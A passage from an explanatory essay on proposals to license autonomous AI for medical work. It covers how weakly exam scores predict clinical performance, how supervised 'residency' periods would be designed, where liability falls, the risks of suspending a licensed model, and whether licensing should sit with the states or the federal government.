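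In August, Emanuel and other authors went further, predicting that superior autonomous AI would probably be ready for some medical work by 2030 and arguing that keeping people in the loop might make results worse, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who used it gives that argument some support, though it used written cases rather than patients. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, disagreed and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. His example does not quite address the prediction, which concerned thinking tasks in some settings, not all of emergency care.

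### Replies to the licensing proposals

We can infer less from a model's examination score than from a person's. Someone who passes a medical examination has usually also learned to notice when a patient is frightened and to ask a colleague for help, but a model can pass without either ability. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared examination-style scores with 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the examination-style tests agreed with one another much more closely. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests built from licensing questions need to reflect real clinical tasks before they can measure progress.

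The supervised period is meant to fill this gap, so its design matters more than the examination score. Reviewers would need enough cases to include rare errors and a way to recognise them. Where doctors disagree about the right answer, the residency would measure whether the AI satisfied its supervisors, as it does with human residents. Society accepts this for humans partly because one doctor's undetected weakness affects a limited number of patients.

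Responsibility is another difficulty. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" that could make regulation more flexible, but ask who would be responsible and whether regulators have enough expertise. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* makes the related point that health law assumes decisions come from people and institutions that can answer for their errors. Bressman and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for riskier functions, and developers would become liable as the system worked more independently on lower-risk ones.

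Suspending a model could also disrupt care for far more patients than suspending one doctor. If a model treats two million people, they may all lose their care on the same day, which may make the board hesitate to suspend it. The licence would therefore need a plan for who takes over the patients' care.

States could start licensing before anyone agrees on standards. In another article for Penn LDI, Bressman compares Utah's approach with early medicine, before doctors agreed on proper training, and says he wants clear standards first. Utah's own medical licensing board wanted to suspend the approach. Bergman proposes that Congress create a federal office to certify competence and leave states to regulate supervision and the scope of practice.

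Even a licensed system would have limits. Bergman's rural AI may perform only certain functions in one kind of clinic, and must hand over cases that look serious or fall outside its scope. Those limits are an ODD written in broader terms, and "looks serious" is unclear in borderline cases, just as Hart's "vehicle" is. A doctor who meets an unfamiliar disease is expected to know when to ask for help. The residency would have to test directly whether the system knows this too, using patients whose problems lie just outside the licence and who don't tell the system that they do.
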